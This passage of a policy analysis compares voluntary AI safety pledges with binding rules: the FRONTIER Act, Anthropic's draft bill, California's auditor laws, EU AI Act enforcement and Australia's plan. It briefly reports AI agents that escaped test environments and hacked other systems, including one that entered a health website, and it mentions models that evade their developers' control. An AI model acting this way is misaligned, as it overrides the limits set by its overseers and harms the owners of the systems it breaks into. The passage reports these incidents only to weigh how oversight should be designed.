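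The timetable makes this more serious, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable one received a licence. If Congress passed the bill at the end of 2026 and the Under Secretary took the full 180 days, the first compulsory assessments might begin in mid-2028. The bill does not delay its override of state law, so California's incident-reporting rules could lapse before the federal reporting system was ready. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

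An older Senate bill, proposed in 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have made Department of Energy testing compulsory for developers above a computing threshold. Companies would have had to submit models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers could not have skipped the test to benefit from an earlier release. But like Hassabis's proposed review, the bill could have missed internal models, which the FRONTIER Act covers explicitly.

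### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published details of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a system of independent evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that identified an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

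Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a draft under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. It would also require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the department.

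Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the draft bill, the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold uses the same figures.

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ more in the dangers they cover and in who can act as a verifier. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as crimes such as extortion and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. It also requires each verifier to hold a licence, while Anthropic's draft requires registration, which appears to be less demanding. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank,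 called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, and after June, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want that protection. Judges can act within hours in an emergency. Evidence may be a bigger problem than speed, because the government would have to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could act, perhaps while the company still held most of the relevant records. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop the model first and argue about the evidence afterwards.

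Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing that a court should be able to suspend its products, but its draft bill would also override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the merits of its position depend on whether its bill is strong enough. After safety advocates objected, the company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026).

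A third federal measure may follow. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks from AI, according to The News International.

### California regulates the auditors

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from companies that break the law, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). The law does not require outside audits. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that earlier proposals required them, but lawmakers removed the requirement.

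On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations that have shown they can assess AI risks. AB 1405 requires every auditor who checks compliance with state AI law to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists AB 1405's conditions. Auditors cannot have financial or employment interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and cannot review their own earlier work. They also cannot assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and face action by the attorney general.

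Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and the text of SB 813 states this explicitly (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). SB 813 offers an incentive instead. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour, although the wording is unclear.

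This could make an audit more valuable to a developer without any threat of a fine. But the provision covers only whether an audit was performed, not what it found. Unless courts considered the findings, a company could use a highly critical report as evidence that it had been careful.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out sooner and to consult experts on stronger measures. One measure would require frontier developers to host a verification organisation on site, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Under others, these organisations would verify developers' safety frameworks and regularly test a "kill switch" for shutting down frontier models. The agency's recommendations were due by 16 November, and it must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027. The ban on unregistered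 auditors begins in January 2029.

If lawmakers required on-site verification, Anthropic would have to give METR the position it now grants voluntarily. California could make such a rule hard to avoid because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. For now, Illinois goes further than California because it will require audits.

### Powers already in force in Europe

The European Union has the strongest powers of the jurisdictions compared here. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's daily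 fines, the maximum fine rises with the provider's turnover.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer does not choose the experts and can be fined for refusing access to the model, which removes the main conflict of interest in current bilateral agreements. However, developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so an unsafe one could be in use for some time before an investigation ended.

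A developer can still leave by not offering its models in Europe. In the compliance model, *V* is then the value of the European market, which is far larger than anything a voluntary consortium could offer. A developer would rarely give up that market to avoid a repair, though it might delay the release of a particular model there.

The first serious test of Europe's powers may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, over agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The outcome may depend on a research exemption. Some lawyers argue that it covers this kind of model testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, Europe's powers would be weakest over internal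 research models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

### Australia's plan

Australia announced on 10 November that it would make safety rules compulsory for frontier companies operating there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and follow updated standards. A new regulator, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, would enforce the rules through "significant penalties".

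The government has not published a draft law. It has not defined a frontier company, set the penalties, or explained who would choose the evaluators and what they could see. The announcement gives no starting date, and Piper Alderman's summary of it includes no explicit power to stop a release.

On the same day, the government published 18 recommendations from its review of the OpenAI agent that had entered a health website. One was to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. A parliamentary committee had similarly recommended limits on how regulators could use voluntarily disclosed information against a company. The government has accepted the review's recommendations, but the November announcement did not mention such limits.

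These protections weaken deterrence by reducing the penalty after a disclosure, but they also make the government more likely to learn of a problem. In the model, a penalty of 27 and a 50% chance of detection give an expected penalty of 13.5. If the penalty were cut to 18, the chance of detection would have to rise to 75% to keep the expected penalty the same. A sensible rule would protect prompt reports of accidents and exclude companies that had knowingly skipped a safeguard.

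Australia also has less leverage than the EU because its market is smaller. It could gain more leverage by adopting reporting forms and evaluation rules that other countries already use, because withdrawing from Australia would then save a developer little work.

### The pledges and laws compared

| Text and status | Who must submit | Who approves the verifier | Penalty | Can a release be stopped? |
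|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitment**, signed September 2026 | Six companies, by their own promise | Each company | None | Only by the company |
| **FRONTIER Act**, introduced July 2026 | Large developers for yearly audits; very large ones for licensed verification | Commerce licenses verifiers; the developer chooses one | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary if a catastrophe is imminent |
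| **Anthropic's draft**, reported October 2026 | Frontier developers | Evaluators register with Commerce | Amounts not reported | Yes, by a federal judge if a catastrophe is imminent |
| **California's SB 813 and AB 1405**, signed September 2026 | No developer | A state agency registers auditors and designates verification organisations | Auditors can lose their registration and face legal action | No |
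| **EU AI Act**, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission evaluates models or appoints experts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, the Commission can restrict access to the EU market |
| **Australian plan**, announced November 2026 | Frontier companies operating in Australia | Undecided | "Significant", but no amount set | Not specified |

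### The case for starting with voluntary arrangements

Voluntary agreements can begin quickly. METR was working inside Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's essay. If the FRONTIER Act passed at the end of 2026, it might not produce a compulsory verification report until 2028, and models could change several times before then. In mid-October, Congress was out of session until after the midterm elections, according to CNA. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the House's earlier report on AI legislation obsolete. Voluntary agreements were often the only way for American developers to get deep outside scrutiny.

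Developers also have much of the expertise that regulators need. California's SB 813 therefore requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies. Early projects can show which kinds of access are useful before lawmakers write them into law. For instance, METR had difficulty obtaining complete transcripts at OpenAI, which is a good argument for letting verifiers draw their own samples.

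BSA, a trade group for software companies, argued that California's verification scheme was premature even after amendments made audits voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that opponents of an earlier draft of the federal bill complained of an "aggressive auditing regime". Such concerns are a better argument against writing test methods into law than against compulsory audits. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it would license verifiers and leave detailed technical standards out of the statute.

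### Do voluntary arrangements delay binding rules?

Critics fear that pledges relieve the pressure for legislation. Duball describes the White House commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. An official who wants to avoid a new law can point to the audits companies have promised, and companies can ask for time to show that their system works. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, but it sets no date or test for deciding.

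Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones that the risks would remain without interventions that "actually change the incentives that companies face". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race could reduce them. The compliance model supports their point, since promises that improve detection without adding a penalty may have little effect. The chemical industry's self-regulatory programme also raises concern, because it seems to have improved companies' reputations more than it reduced their emissions.

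There is less evidence that voluntary arrangements have delayed a law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committees two months before the White House ceremony and had taken no other reported action. California lawmakers made SB 813's audits voluntary on 24 August, also before the ceremony. Industry lobbying and political disagreement could explain both outcomes without the accord. By contrast, Australia moved towards binding rules during the busiest months of voluntary activity, after an AI agent had entered one of its government's websites.

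Voluntary oversight could also make legislation easier. Officials can draft better rules if evaluators have already tried them, and lawmakers can point to documented failures. This only helps if evaluators publish what went wrong with their access and developers don't use the pilot as a reason to delay legislation. A pledge with an expiry date would make such delay easier to notice. For example, the White House signatories could have promised to support a statutory audit requirement by the end of 2027 unless published evidence showed that their own system worked better.

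Without waiting for Congress, developers could also make their promises harder to abandon. Each member of a consortium could place money with an independent trustee and forfeit the deposit if it ignored a confirmed finding or left during an assessment. In the example where membership was worth 6, a deposit worth 4 would raise the developer's loss from leaving to 10, enough to make it comply. The trustee would need clear rules for disputed findings, and large companies would have to deposit enough for the loss to matter. The contract would still bind only the companies that signed it, so it would not affect a competitor that never joined.
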